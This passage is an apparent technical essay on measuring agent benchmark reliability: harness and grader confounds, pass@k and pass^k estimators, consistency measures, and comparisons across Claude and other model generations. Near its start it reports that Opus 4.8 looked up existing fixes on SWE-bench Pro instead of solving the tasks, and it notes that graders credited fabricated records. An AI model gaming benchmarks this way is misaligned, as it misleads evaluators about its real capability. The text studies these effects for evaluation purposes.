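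A test environment can also make tasks too easy. Cursor, which makes a coding product, examined successful runs by Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and judged that in 63% of them the model had looked up the existing fix instead of working it out. When Cursor closed off the project's history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If an evaluator tested an old model in the open environment and its successor in the closed one, the successor could appear 14 points worse for this reason alone. Cursor has a commercial interest in such comparisons, although its own model's score fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

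### When the harness does the model's work

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which the harness and the grader both hid differences between models. In the benchmark, ComtradeBench, an agent has to collect trade records from a simulated and deliberately faulty data service. The agent must fetch every page, retry failed requests, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the result. In the original version, the harness did all of this and the model only filled in a few slots. Claude and Kimi both averaged 97.5 points, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

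The original grader also failed to compare the submitted records with the correct ones. It checked the form of the submission and the agent's own report about it, so an invented set of records scored 0.987, the same as the correct set.

The researchers changed the harness so that the model had to do the work itself, and they graded the submitted records against the true ones. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of submitted records that are correct with the share of correct records that the model submitted. With both changes, eight models scored from 0.974 (Claude Fable 5) down to 0.000 (two open models) across five tasks with ten generated versions each.

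To test the changes separately, they ran seven models on one task under every combination. When the harness did the work, all seven submitted identical data, so a better grader made no difference. When the models did the work, the choice of grader mattered a great deal:

| Model, working without the harness's help | Original grader | F1 against the true records |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
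| Claude Fable 5 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.523 | 0.000 |

Fable 5, the newer model, scored lower than Sonnet 4.6 under the original grader, although both got every record right in all five runs. The difference must come from something else the grader scores, such as efficiency or record-keeping.

Removing the harness's help also revealed inconsistency. GPT-5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost the same average over the five tasks (0.930 and 0.924), but GPT-5's worst run scored 0 and Haiku 4.5's worst scored 0.787. GPT-4o solved the task with duplicates in 14 of 30 further runs. Its seemingly random failures depended on whether it recovered from one mistake, an off-by-one request for page 0. It changed that request at some point in all 14 successes and never in the 16 failures. The original harness would have hidden this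 pattern completely.

However, a harness that gives no help also affects scores, because the model has to write out every record itself. Llama-3.3-70B scored zero because it submitted nothing usable, even though it could fetch most of the data when the harness gave partial help. The full experiment also covers only one kind of work, and the strongest models had already reached the maximum score on two of the benchmark's five tasks.

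Zhang and colleagues found no fault of this kind in τ-bench's grader, which gave zero to a run with a corrupted database entry. But switching among τ-bench's four harnesses changed one model's score by up to 0.267, or four of the 15 tasks. With one run per task, none of the differences was statistically significant.

### Controls for a fair comparison

An evaluator comparing two versions needs to test each at least twice, once in a common harness and once in a harness suited to that model. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* runs every model in a common harness, Terminus-2, which keeps the tools and instructions equal but may favor one model by accident. A tailored harness shows more of what each model can do, but the result depends on how much effort went into the tailoring. If the new model scores lower in both, the harness is an unlikely cause. If it scores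 lower only in the common one, the evaluator should suspect a poor fit before blaming the model.

Both models should run during the same period, on the same machines and in mixed order, so that a temporary slowdown affects them equally. Anthropic suggests spreading the runs over different times of day and several days.

Time and token budgets are harder to match, because an equal time limit favors the faster service and an equal token limit favors the model that uses fewer tokens. A practical solution is to set the limits high enough that few runs reach them, and to publish how many did. Testing several effort settings shows whether the score drops at all of them.

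The log should record every rate limit, shortened answer, crash, timeout, refusal and change of model. Suppose the old model passes 70 of 100 runs and loses one to infrastructure, while the new model passes 66 and loses six:

| Lost runs | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| Left out | 70.7% | 70.2% |
| Counted as passes | 71.0% | 72.0% |

The four-point drop depends entirely on how the evaluator treats seven runs. Repeating them is better than leaving them out, because crashed runs might have failed anyway, as most of them would have in Anthropic's memory experiment. For its public leaderboard, Epoch AI normally makes sure that no errors remain before it reports a score.

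Repeating a run is fair if a server failed, but less clearly fair if the model used up the available memory or time, because a user with the same limits would face the same failure. The evaluator should decide in advance which failures belong to the model and publish the score with and without the repeated runs. Refusals also need two scores, one that counts them as failures and one that includes the substitute's answers.

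## Separating the two with repeated runs

Once the test conditions match and chance is unlikely to explain the lower score, a table of how many runs each model passed on each task can usually show whether the new model solves fewer tasks or solves the same tasks less often.

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Suppose a model passes c of its n runs on a task, and the evaluator wants to estimate pass@k (at least one pass in k runs) and pass^k (k passes in k runs) for some k no larger than n. Imagine drawing k of the n runs at random. There are C(n, k) ways to do this. In C(n − c, k) of them every run drawn is a failure, and in C(c, k) of them every run is a pass. The estimates for the task are therefore

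$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and the benchmark's values are the averages over all tasks. The first formula comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), who used it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to score programs that a model had written. Yao and colleagues introduced the second with τ-bench.

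Here are both estimates for three tasks with ten runs each and k = 3, so there are 120 possible draws:

| Passes in ten runs | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 70% | 1 − 1/120 = 99.2% | 35/120 = 29.2% |
| 1 | 10% | 1 − 84/120 = 30% | 0% |
| Average | 60% | 76.4% | 43.1% |

The formulas above are right on average for any number of runs. Simply cubing the observed success rate, which would give the middle task a pass^3 of 0.7³, or 34.3%, overestimates pass^3 on average. If a task has a true success rate of 50% and the evaluator makes three runs, this shortcut gives an average pass^3 of 25%, twice the correct 12.5%. Using the observed rate in the same way for pass@3 gives an average that is too low, at 75% instead of 87.5%.

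Running each task more than k times makes the pass^k estimate steadier. With k = 3, a task run three times can only score 0 or 1, while a task run ten times can also score many values in between.

When k equals n, its largest possible value, pass@n is the share of tasks with at least one pass, and pass^n is the share with no failures. Lia and Dipta (2026) call these the ceiling and the floor in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*. As the number of runs grows, the ceiling tends to rise and the floor tends to fall, even if the model hasn't changed. Giving the old model three runs per task and the new one ten would therefore make the new model look both more capable and less reliable than it is.

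### Outcome consistency

Pass^k falls when a model becomes less dependable, but it also falls when the model solves fewer tasks. Rabanser and colleagues designed outcome consistency, the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, so that it does not depend on the score. The formula starts from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. Dividing by this maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

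$$1-\frac{p(1-p)}{0.25} = (2p-1)^2$$

Outcome consistency is closely related to the probability that two runs of the same task have the same result, which is p² + (1 − p)², or [1 + (2p − 1)²]/2. In the invented example with 100 tasks, the old model's consistency of 0.89 means that two runs agree about 94% of the time, and the new model's 0.23 means that they agree about 62% of the time.

The measure counts tasks that a model always fails as consistent, which can make a worse model look better. If the new model failed half of its 80 tasks on every run, its score would fall from 48 to 24 and its consistency would rise from 0.23 to 0.62. The formula is also symmetrical, so a task contributes 0.64 whether its success rate is 90% or 10%. The measure therefore misses a drop from 90% to 10%, which is one of the worst changes that can happen between two versions of a model.

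A broken task can also look like a lack of capability, because a model may fail it on every run. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24. Accuracy was clearly higher on the clean tasks, but consistency did not reliably improve. You would expect this if models failed many of the broken tasks every time.

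With K runs of a task whose success rate is p, the consistency estimate is too high by 4p(1 − p)/K on average. At the five runs that Rabanser and colleagues used, the estimate for a task with a 50% success rate averages 0.2, although the true value is 0. A model run five times per task can therefore look more consistent than an identical one run ten times.

### Aptitude and unreliability

Another approach is to compare a model's best runs with its worst. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, which first circulated as a preprint in 2025, define two measures for each instruction a model receives:

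- Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the model's scores over repeated runs.
- Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th.

They then average each measure over all instructions.

The researchers used these measures to study what happens when a user reveals a request bit by bit. One math problem asks how long someone needs to make 60 snowballs while some of them melt. In one condition, the model gets the whole problem at once. In the other, a simulated user first asks how long it will take, and only later mentions the hourly rate, the target and the melting. The experiment tested 15 models on six kinds of work, such as writing code and database queries. Each kind had about 100 instructions, with ten runs per instruction in each condition.

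Average performance was 39% lower when the information came in pieces. Aptitude fell by only 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 90th percentile score fell from 80 to 66 and the 10th percentile score from 60 to 18, so its worst runs declined much more than its best runs. Rewording is unlikely to have caused the drop, because the models kept about 95% of their original performance in a control condition where all the pieces came in one message.

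The study compares two conditions for the same model, and most of its tasks are much shorter than agentic ones. It is therefore better evidence for the method than for any claim about successive Claude models.

Laban and colleagues explain their measures with ten instructions and ten runs of each. A model at first passes nine instructions every time and never passes the tenth. Its average score then falls from 90 to 60, which can happen in very different ways:

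| Situation | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Always passes six instructions, never the other four | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Passes nine instructions six or seven times out of ten | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Always passes three, passes five others six times out of ten | 60 | 80 | 50 |

(The paper gives 60 for the last unreliability value, but its own definition gives 50, because only five of the ten instructions have mixed results.)

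Percentiles work well for scores on a scale, such as the dollar balances of Vending-Bench 2, but they are crude for pass-or-fail results. With ten runs, two passes are enough for an aptitude of 100 on a task, and two failures are enough to bring the 10th percentile down to 0. If passes on a task fall from eight to two, aptitude and unreliability both stay at 100, although the model now fails the task most of the time.

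Lia and Dipta adapt the idea to pass-or-fail tasks. They count a capability loss when a model no longer solves a task on any attempt, and a reliability loss when it still solves the task on some attempts but not all. Their benchmark, BACKDROP, adds hazards to a simulated world of apps, such as a message from a friend that contradicts the user's request. Unlike in the conversation study, all 13 models with repeated runs lost more capability than reliability. But those models had only four attempts per task, so some of the apparent capability losses may be tasks they would still solve occasionally.

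### Splitting a drop in two

None of these measures says how many points of a drop come from each cause. A simple identity does. Let A be the share of tasks that a model passes at least once, and let q be its mean success rate on those tasks. Tasks without a pass add nothing to the score, so

$$\text{score} = A \times q$$

In the invented example, the old model's score is 0.60 × 0.95 and the new model's is 0.80 × 0.60.

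To divide the change between the two factors, the evaluator has to decide which value of one factor to hold fixed while the other changes. Holding q at the old model's 0.95 makes the gain from A worth 19 points, and holding it at the new model's 0.60 makes the same gain worth 12. Using the average of the two avoids an arbitrary choice:

$$A_2q_2-A_1q_1 = (A_2-A_1)\,\frac{q_1+q_2}{2} + (q_2-q_1)\,\frac{A_1+A_2}{2}$$

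The subscript 1 stands for the old model and 2 for the new one. The first term, the gain from solving more tasks, is 0.20 × 0.775, or +15.5 points. The second, the loss from passing them less often, is −0.35 × 0.70, or −24.5 points. They add up to the nine-point drop.

Readers can often calculate the split from published results because it takes only two numbers for each model. If a developer reports pass@1 and pass@n for n runs per task, A is pass@n and q is pass@1 divided by pass@n.

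### Why the split needs results for each task

The simple split can be badly misleading because q is averaged over a different set of tasks for each model. Suppose a newer model still solves each of the old model's 60 tasks 95% of the time, and also solves each of 20 hard tasks one time in five. It does no worse on any task, and the score rises from 57 to 61. But q falls from 0.95 to about 0.76 because the added tasks are hard. The formula then gives a loss of 13.1 points from lower reliability and a gain of 17.1 points from A.

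The reverse can also happen. If a newer model stops solving those 20 hard tasks and nothing else changes, its score falls by four points and q goes up. An evaluator who relied on the simple split would conclude that the newer model had become more reliable, when it had only stopped solving tasks that the older model solved occasionally.

Comparing the models one task at a time avoids this error. The evaluator sorts the tasks into those that both models passed at least once, those that only the new model passed, and those that only the old model passed. The change in score is then

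$$\frac{1}{T}\left[\sum_{\text{both}}(p_{2}-p_{1}) + \sum_{\text{only new}}p_{2} - \sum_{\text{only old}}p_{1}\right]$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' success rates on a task and T is the number of tasks. The sum over shared tasks measures the change in reliability, and the other two sums measure capability gained and lost.

| Change between the models | From A | From q | Shared tasks | Newly solved | No longer solved |
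|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example (−9) | +15.5 | −24.5 | −21 | +12 | 0 |
| 20 hard tasks gained (+4) | +17.1 | −13.1 | 0 | +4 | 0 |
| 20 hard tasks lost (−4) | −17.1 | +13.1 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

In the original example, both versions point to the same cause, but only the task-level amounts correspond to losses and gains on particular tasks.

A comparison by task also reveals exchanges. If the new model gains 20 tasks and loses 20 others, A does not change, but a user who depends on the lost tasks will notice. The total for shared tasks can hide exchanges too, since a total of zero could mean that nothing changed or that large gains and losses canceled out. Listing the biggest changes in each direction is therefore useful, though with only a few runs per task, some of them will be due to chance.

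### Too few runs

All of these splits depend on knowing which tasks a model can solve, and a small number of runs gives a poor answer. With only one run per task, A is the same as the score and q is always 1, so the whole drop looks like lower capability. For the invented example, whose drop comes entirely from lower reliability, the simple split would typically give these results:

| Runs per task | Points from A | Points from q |
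|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9.0 | 0 |
| 2 | +6.1 | −15.1 |
| 3 | +11.8 | −20.8 |
| 5 | +14.9 | −23.9 |
| 10 | +15.5 | −24.5 |

Two runs are enough to get the signs right here, but only because the new model passes its tasks fairly often. If it passed a task one time in five, three runs would all fail about half the time, and ten runs would all fail about one time in nine.

The task-level version has the same weakness. The new model has a 60% success rate on each of the 60 shared tasks, so with three runs each it will fail all three on about four of them. Those four tasks would look like 3.6 points of lost capability, even though the model has lost none.

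One remedy that needs little extra compute is to rerun only the tasks that one model passed and the other never did. The evaluator should score both models on those tasks using only the new runs, because the old results determined which tasks were chosen. The new runs may show that the old model's one pass in five was luck, or that the new model solves a task fairly often despite having failed it five times.

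Even many failures do not prove that a model can't do a task. If it fails ten runs out of ten, its true success rate could be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 failures in 100 runs, the upper limit is about 3%, which is low enough to ignore for most purposes. These limits apply only to the harness and budget used in the test.

### Too many runs

More runs bring the opposite problem, because each run is another chance to pass without solving the task. If a grader wrongly accepts 2% of failed runs, pass@1 barely changes. But over 50 runs, the model has a 64% chance of at least one false pass on a task it can't do at all, and the evaluator will then count that task as one the model can solve.

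Laban and colleagues discuss a similar problem in their own experiment. A model in the piecemeal condition could answer after every message and got credit for its best answer, so it could score through an early guess, an answer remembered from training, or lenient grading. The researchers note that performance in the piecemeal condition was still much lower despite this advantage. The flaw therefore biased the results against their conclusion, but in a comparison of two models it could favor either one, since the model that guesses more would seem more capable.

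One easy check is to grade an agent that does nothing. After removing one scenario that such an agent could pass, Lia and Dipta confirmed that it would fail each of their 3,678 task variants. They also cite an audit which found that another benchmark counted empty responses as successes. On those tasks, a model that did nothing would have had perfect pass@k, pass^k and consistency.

### The shape of the curve

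Plotting pass@k against k makes both problems easier to see. The table extends the invented example to 100 runs and adds a case where the grader wrongly accepts 2% of the narrow model's failed runs. The narrow model always passes 48 tasks and can't do the other 52.

| k | Old model | New model | Narrow model, weak grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.0 | 48.0 | 49.0 |
| 2 | 59.9 | 67.2 | 50.1 |
| 5 | 60.0 | 79.2 | 53.0 |
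| 10 | 60.0 | 80.0 | 57.5 |
| 50 | 60.0 | 80.0 | 81.1 |
| 100 | 60.0 | 80.0 | 93.1 |

The new model's curve crosses the old one's at the second attempt and levels off above it, which is typical when a score drops because of lower reliability. If the new model had lost capability, its curve would have leveled off below the old one's.

The narrow model's curve rises slowly and hasn't leveled off after 50 attempts. An evaluator who looked only at pass@50 would rank that model above the new one. A slow rise doesn't prove that the grader is at fault, though, because a model that really solves many tasks once in 50 attempts would produce the same curve.

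Real curves from a handful of runs often stop before they level off. In Lia and Dipta's clean test world, Qwen3.5 122B-A10B, a small open model, solved 33.1% of tasks with one attempt and 64.9% with up to four, and its score was still rising. An evaluator can conclude that the model is able to solve at least 64.9% of the tasks, but can't tell where its limit is.

### Reading the runs that passed

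Somebody has to read the runs to tell a rare success from a lucky one. Tasks with only one or two passes should come first, because a single false pass can move a task from the unsolved group to the solved one. These passing runs are usually few, so reading them takes much less time than reading all the failures.

The reader should check whether the model had the information it needed when it acted. If a model in the snowball problem gives the right answer before the user has mentioned the melting, it was guessing or had seen the problem before. The equivalent in an agentic task is a model that changes the right booking without looking it up.

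A run can also pass despite a careless step. One hazard in BACKDROP is an error message that leaves unclear whether an order or payment went through. An agent that tries again without checking may pay twice. Lia and Dipta recorded this behavior separately from the task's grade. In 51.2% of the runs where an agent mishandled the error, the app refused the repeated request. Without this protection, the agent would have paid twice, so a pass in such a run is weaker evidence that the model can handle the task.

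## What repeated runs show across model generations

If a newer model scores lower only because it is less reliable, its pass@1 and pass^k over repeated runs will be lower than its predecessor's, while its pass@k will be as high or higher. Few studies report all three measures for successive Claude models under one setup, and in those that do, the newer model usually scored higher. Those studies still show whether reliability improves along with the number of tasks models can solve.

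### Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 on office work

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 three times each on the 161 tasks in its General group. The agent works with simulated services such as email, a calendar, a help desk and a customer database, and each service logs the requests it receives. In one task, an email asks the agent to notify "Manager Zhang" about a budget review, but the contact list has three people of that name. An agent that writes to any of them without asking scores zero.

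Each run gets a score between 0 and 1. When no tool errors occur, the score is 0.2 plus 0.8 times the share of the task the agent completed, and any forbidden action sets it to zero. A run passes at 0.75, so the agent has to complete about 69% of the task.

Pass@3 rose from 80.8% for Opus 4.6 to 91.3% for Opus 4.8, and pass^3 rose from 70.8% to 75.2%. With 161 tasks, these percentages correspond to the following counts:

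| Tasks passed in | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| all three runs | 114 | 121 |
| one or two runs | 16 | 26 |
| no run | 31 | 14 |

Ye and colleagues report that the average score rose from 80.6% to 84.6%, but they don't report pass@1. The counts still put bounds on it. For Opus 4.6, pass@1 was at most 77.4%, the value if every task in the middle row had two passes. For Opus 4.8, it was at least 80.5%, the value if every task in that row had one pass. The newer model's pass@1 was therefore at least three points higher than the older model's.

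The gap between pass@3 and pass^3 grew from 10.0 to 16.1 points. This doesn't prove a loss of reliability, because the same counts could arise without Opus 4.8 doing worse on any task. Of the tasks Opus 4.6 never passed, Opus 4.8 may have passed seven in all three runs and ten in only some. Those ten would be improvements, yet they would widen the gap. Alternatively, Opus 4.8 may have become erratic on some tasks that Opus 4.6 always passed and made up for them elsewhere. Only a task-by-task comparison can show which happened.

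The other two pairs of models differ in how much of the newer model's gain was reliable. GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, passed 15 more tasks at least once than GLM 5 Turbo did, and 14 more tasks in all three runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gained 8.5 points of pass@3 over GPT-5.4 but only 2.7 points of pass^3. Ye and colleagues conclude that the gap between solving a task once and solving it every time is widening among the strongest models, though it grew by only 0.6 points from GLM 5 Turbo to GLM 5.2.

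Two features of the scoring affect how many tasks fall in the middle row. A run that scores 0.74 fails and one that scores 0.76 passes, so two nearly identical runs can count as inconsistent. A language model also grades the open-ended parts of each answer. It agreed with human graders on 96 of 100 sampled items from the General group, so its grading could still cause a few mixed results.

The amount of reasoning matters much more for some models than for others. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a pass^3 of 32.3% at the low reasoning setting, 34.2% at medium and 55.9% at high, while GPT-5.4 stayed between 57.8% and 61.5%. Testing two versions of a model at different settings could therefore produce what looks like a sharp drop in reliability. Ye and colleagues avoided this by using the highest setting each model offered.

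Even at its highest setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro was less consistent than Opus 4.6. The two models had the same pass@3, but Gemini passed 90 tasks in all three runs, compared with 114 for Opus 4.6.

### Three Claude models in a game editor

*OpenGameEval* gives steadier estimates for each task because it ran all 13 models 16 times per task. The tasks take place in Roblox Studio, the editor for building Roblox games. In one task, the model has to make every light in a school start switched on. It must work out for itself where the lights are, which setting controls them and which scripts read that setting. A program then checks the edited scene and, for many tasks, plays the game to see whether it behaves correctly.

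The 84 core tasks ask for new features or changes, and 29 further tasks ask the model to repair a planted fault. From the 16 runs, the developers estimated the chance of at least one pass in five runs and of five passes in five:

| Model | Core: pass@1 | Core: pass@5 | Core: pass^5 | Repair: pass@1 | Repair: pass@5 | Repair: pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 45.5% | 60.8% | 30.7% | 59.1% | 78.8% | 41.6% |
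| Opus 4.8 | 51.5% | 65.9% | 35.0% | 62.7% | 76.6% | 46.1% |
| Fable 5 | 51.7% | 63.7% | 39.4% | 65.5% | 80.4% | 48.8% |

Across all 13 models, success on the core tasks is on average about 31 points lower on pass^5 than on pass@5. The gap is smallest for Claude Fable 5, at 24 points, and largest for GLM-5, at 41.

From Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, all three measures rose by four to six points on the core tasks, but pass^3 fell by almost five points on Toolathlon, the benchmark of office and research tasks. Opus 4.8 therefore did not become less consistent at everything, and the drop on Toolathlon may have been due to chance or something specific to those tasks.

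Fable 5 had nearly the same pass@1 as Opus 4.8 on the core tasks, but a slightly lower pass@5 and a higher pass^5. If the differences are real, Fable 5 could do slightly fewer tasks but did them more reliably, the opposite of what we would expect under the unreliability hypothesis. However, the two models belong to different lines of Claude, and the differences are two tasks in pass@5 and fewer than four in pass^5. Each score has a standard error of about five percentage points.

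The test setup probably had little effect on these comparisons. Every run had a 300-second limit. The newer models hit it more often, in 2.2% of core runs for Opus 4.8 and 2.3% for Fable 5, compared with 0.8% for Opus 4.7. Leaving out those runs would change any Claude model's pass@1 by at most 1.2 points.

A newer model may also have seen more of a public benchmark during training. The developers released 46 of the core tasks in October 2025 without solutions and 38 in April 2026 with solutions. If newer models had memorized the solutions, they should have improved more on the tasks released with them. For Claude, the difference between the two groups changed by only 0.7 points from older to newer models, opposite to the effect expected from memorization. The test isn't very sensitive, and it can't detect memorization that affects both generations equally.

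### The same average from different tasks

Scores can stay the same while results on individual tasks change a lot. Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash differ by only 0.1 points of pass@1 on the core tasks, but *OpenGameEval* found statistically significant differences between them on 17 of the 84 tasks. One model was ahead on eight of these and the other on nine. In a simulation in which two such models differed only by chance, the same test found a significant difference on fewer than one task on average.

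Most of this disagreement therefore comes from differences in what the models are good at, not from chance. Opus 4.8 ranked first among the 13 models on tasks that change objects in the game and fifth on tasks that require writing scripts. A successor with the same average could have the opposite strengths, and a game developer who mostly wants objects moved would find it worse.

The study also suggests that inspecting objects before acting on them may help explain why the same model passes a task in one run and fails it in another. For some tasks, the developers listed the objects their own solution touches, then compared runs by the same model on the same task. On tasks that only change the scene, runs that inspected all the listed objects before acting on them passed 13.4 percentage points more often than runs that inspected none. On tasks that only need a script, the difference was 9.8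 points.

The first figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1 to 26 points, and the second has an interval from 4 to 16. Neither proves that looking first causes success, because a correct interpretation of the request may lead both to looking in the right places and to making the right change. But if the link is causal, a newer model that tends to act sooner could be less reliable without being less capable.

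An agent that does nothing would pass four of the core tasks every time, because the game already meets their checks. Models still failed three of them in 9% to 22% of runs by breaking something that worked, which is hard to attribute to a lack of capability.

### More tasks solved once, fewer solved every time

The clearest case of two strong models swapping ranks when the measure changes compares two companies' models, not two generations. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 changes to existing software, with five runs per task. Engineers from Toptal, a freelancer network, wrote the requests and the graders. A typical request is about 150 words long, while the engineer's solution typically changes about 470 lines.

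The graders award partial credit, so full credit is the nearest equivalent of a pass:

| Measure | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 67.3% | 63.7% | 46.5% |
| Average score of the best run on each task | 80.9% | 71.4% | 66.7% |
| Runs with full credit | 26.6% | 23.4% | 8.6% |
| Tasks with full credit at least once | 47 | 36 | 25 |
| Tasks with full credit in all five runs | 9 | 15 | 1 |
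| Average standard deviation between runs of a task | 13.6 points | 7.3 points | 16.9 points |

A programmer who can run a model several times and check the results would prefer Opus 5.5, and one who needs the first attempt to be right every time might prefer Astra. Opus 5.5's share of full-credit runs is 3.2 points higher than Astra's. It gained about 6.7 points by fully solving more tasks and lost about 3.5 points by solving them less consistently. This comparison therefore doesn't support the hypothesis, which requires a case where the loss is larger than the gain.

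Astra got full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks and Opus 5.5 on 9, but this difference is weak evidence on its own. Four of those tasks were the same for both models, which leaves 11 that only Astra got and 5 that only Opus 5.5 got. If the models were equally consistent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 21% of the time. Astra's scores also varied less between runs of the same task, which is better evidence that it was more consistent because it draws on partial credit from all 100 tasks.

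Vrdoljak and colleagues also repeated any run that reached the 1,000-step limit or the output limit, which happened in 27 runs by Opus 5.5 and none by Astra. If each of those 27 runs had scored zero instead of the average, Opus 5.5's score would have dropped by about 3.6 points, its entire lead over Astra. The actual drop would probably have been smaller, because an unfinished change can earn partial credit. But a user would experience those runs as failures, so the published results make Opus 5.5 look somewhat more dependable than it was.

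Astra needed a median of 33 steps per run and Opus 5.5 needed 160. The extra steps are a doubtful explanation for the difference in consistency, even though more steps could mean more chances to make a fatal mistake. For every model in the study, run length correlated only weakly with score, between −0.15 and +0.17.

Measuring a model's consistency by its overall benchmark scores can be misleading. Of the seven models, Fable 5.1 varied the most between runs of the same task, yet its five overall scores were the most stable, with a margin of only 0.4 points, because good and bad runs canceled out across the 100 tasks.

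Opus 5.5 did better than Fable 5.1 on every measure in the table except the stability of that total. It solved more tasks at least once, solved more tasks every time, and varied less between runs. A model can be both more capable and more consistent than another, although these two models come from different lines.

### Fifteen models over two years

Rabanser and colleagues covered a longer period, testing 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. Five are from Anthropic: Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model made five attempts at every task in the corrected set of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, and at each of the 165 questions in GAIA, a benchmark that requires models to search the web, read files and combine what they find.

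Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The researchers suggest that the fixed tools and rules of τ-bench make consistent behavior easier than the open web does.

The overall reliability score gives equal weight to consistency, robustness and the quality of a model's confidence estimates. Consistency is the average of whether the model gets the same result, takes similar actions, and uses similar amounts of time and money. Whether a model passes the same task again therefore makes up only a ninth of the total, so the overall score can't be read directly as consistency. A model that reached the right answer every time by a different route would lose points.

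However, the results for outcomes alone support the same conclusion. Outcome consistency was modest for all models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Models also tended to take similar kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary that accompanies the paper, attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a task. That is plausible, but part of the result may come from the formula for outcome consistency, which gives a perfect score to a model that fails every time. The paper similarly explains that some models were more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions because they answered so few correctly that they consistently failed.

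A change of settings between generations also complicates the trend for Claude. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, which removes most of the randomness in a model's choice of words. Reasoning models don't offer this option, so Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 ran at Anthropic's default settings, while the three older Claude models ran at zero. The older models may look more consistent than they would in normal use, so the results may understate Claude's progress in consistency.

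The researchers found that reasoning models were generally more reliable than others despite the disadvantage of a higher temperature, but saw no significant improvement in predictability on GAIA or consistency on τ-bench. Reasoning may have helped consistency on τ-bench and the higher temperature canceled the benefit, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

The study also used only one harness per benchmark, and the paper warns that another could give a qualitatively different picture. The results are good evidence that higher accuracy does not automatically bring higher consistency, but weaker evidence about any particular upgrade, such as the one from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7.

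### No Claude upgrade with the predicted pattern

The changes between Claude models that have all the necessary measures are these, in percentage points. K is three for Claw-Eval and Toolathlon and five for OpenGameEval:

| Change of model | Benchmark | pass@1 | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 | Claw-Eval, General | at least +3 | +10.5 | +4.4 |
| Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 | Toolathlon | +0.6 | +0.9 | −4.7 |
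| Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 | OpenGameEval, core | +6.0 | +5.1 | +4.3 |
| Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 | OpenGameEval, repair | +3.6 | −2.2 | +4.5 |
| Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 | OpenGameEval, core | +0.2 | −2.2 | +4.4 |
| Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 | OpenGameEval, repair | +2.8 | +3.8 | +2.7 |

None of these studies shows a newer Claude model with a higher pass@k but a lower pass@1 than its predecessor, because pass@1 does not fall in any row. Toolathlon comes closest. The share of tasks passed every time fell and the share passed at least once rose slightly, but together these changes left the headline score almost unchanged.

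Unreliability could still have caused the drops that did occur. On Vending-Bench 2, where Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 earned much less than Opus 4.7, the published results include only averages, not the balance of each run. Claude improved on the benchmarks that have good repeated-run data, so those data can't explain a decline on other benchmarks.

A pair of Google models comes much closer to the predicted pattern. On the 29 repair tasks of *OpenGameEval*, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored lower than the older Gemini 3 Flash, while two generations of GLM moved in the opposite direction:

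| Model | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.3% | 74.3% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.4% | 73.8% | 26.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 50.2% | 74.7% | 21.3% |
| GLM-5 | 59.1% | 75.1% | 35.5% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash's pass@1 fell by 4.9 points, although its pass@5 hardly changed. When the drop is split into reach and success rate, about 4.5 points come from a lower success rate on tasks the model could still solve. Timeouts don't explain the drop, since both models ran out of time in about 2% of runs. GLM-5's pass@1 rose by nearly nine points with almost no change in pass@5, so it improved by solving about the same share of tasks more reliably.

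The evidence for the Gemini drop is still weak. The fall of 15.8 points in pass^5 corresponds to fewer than five tasks. Without pairing results by task, the drop would have to be about 22 points to be statistically significant. The benchmark includes nine pairs of older and newer models, each pair from the same developer and tested on two sets of tasks, so one striking result could easily be luck. On the 84 core tasks, the same two Gemini models differed by a point or less on all three measures.

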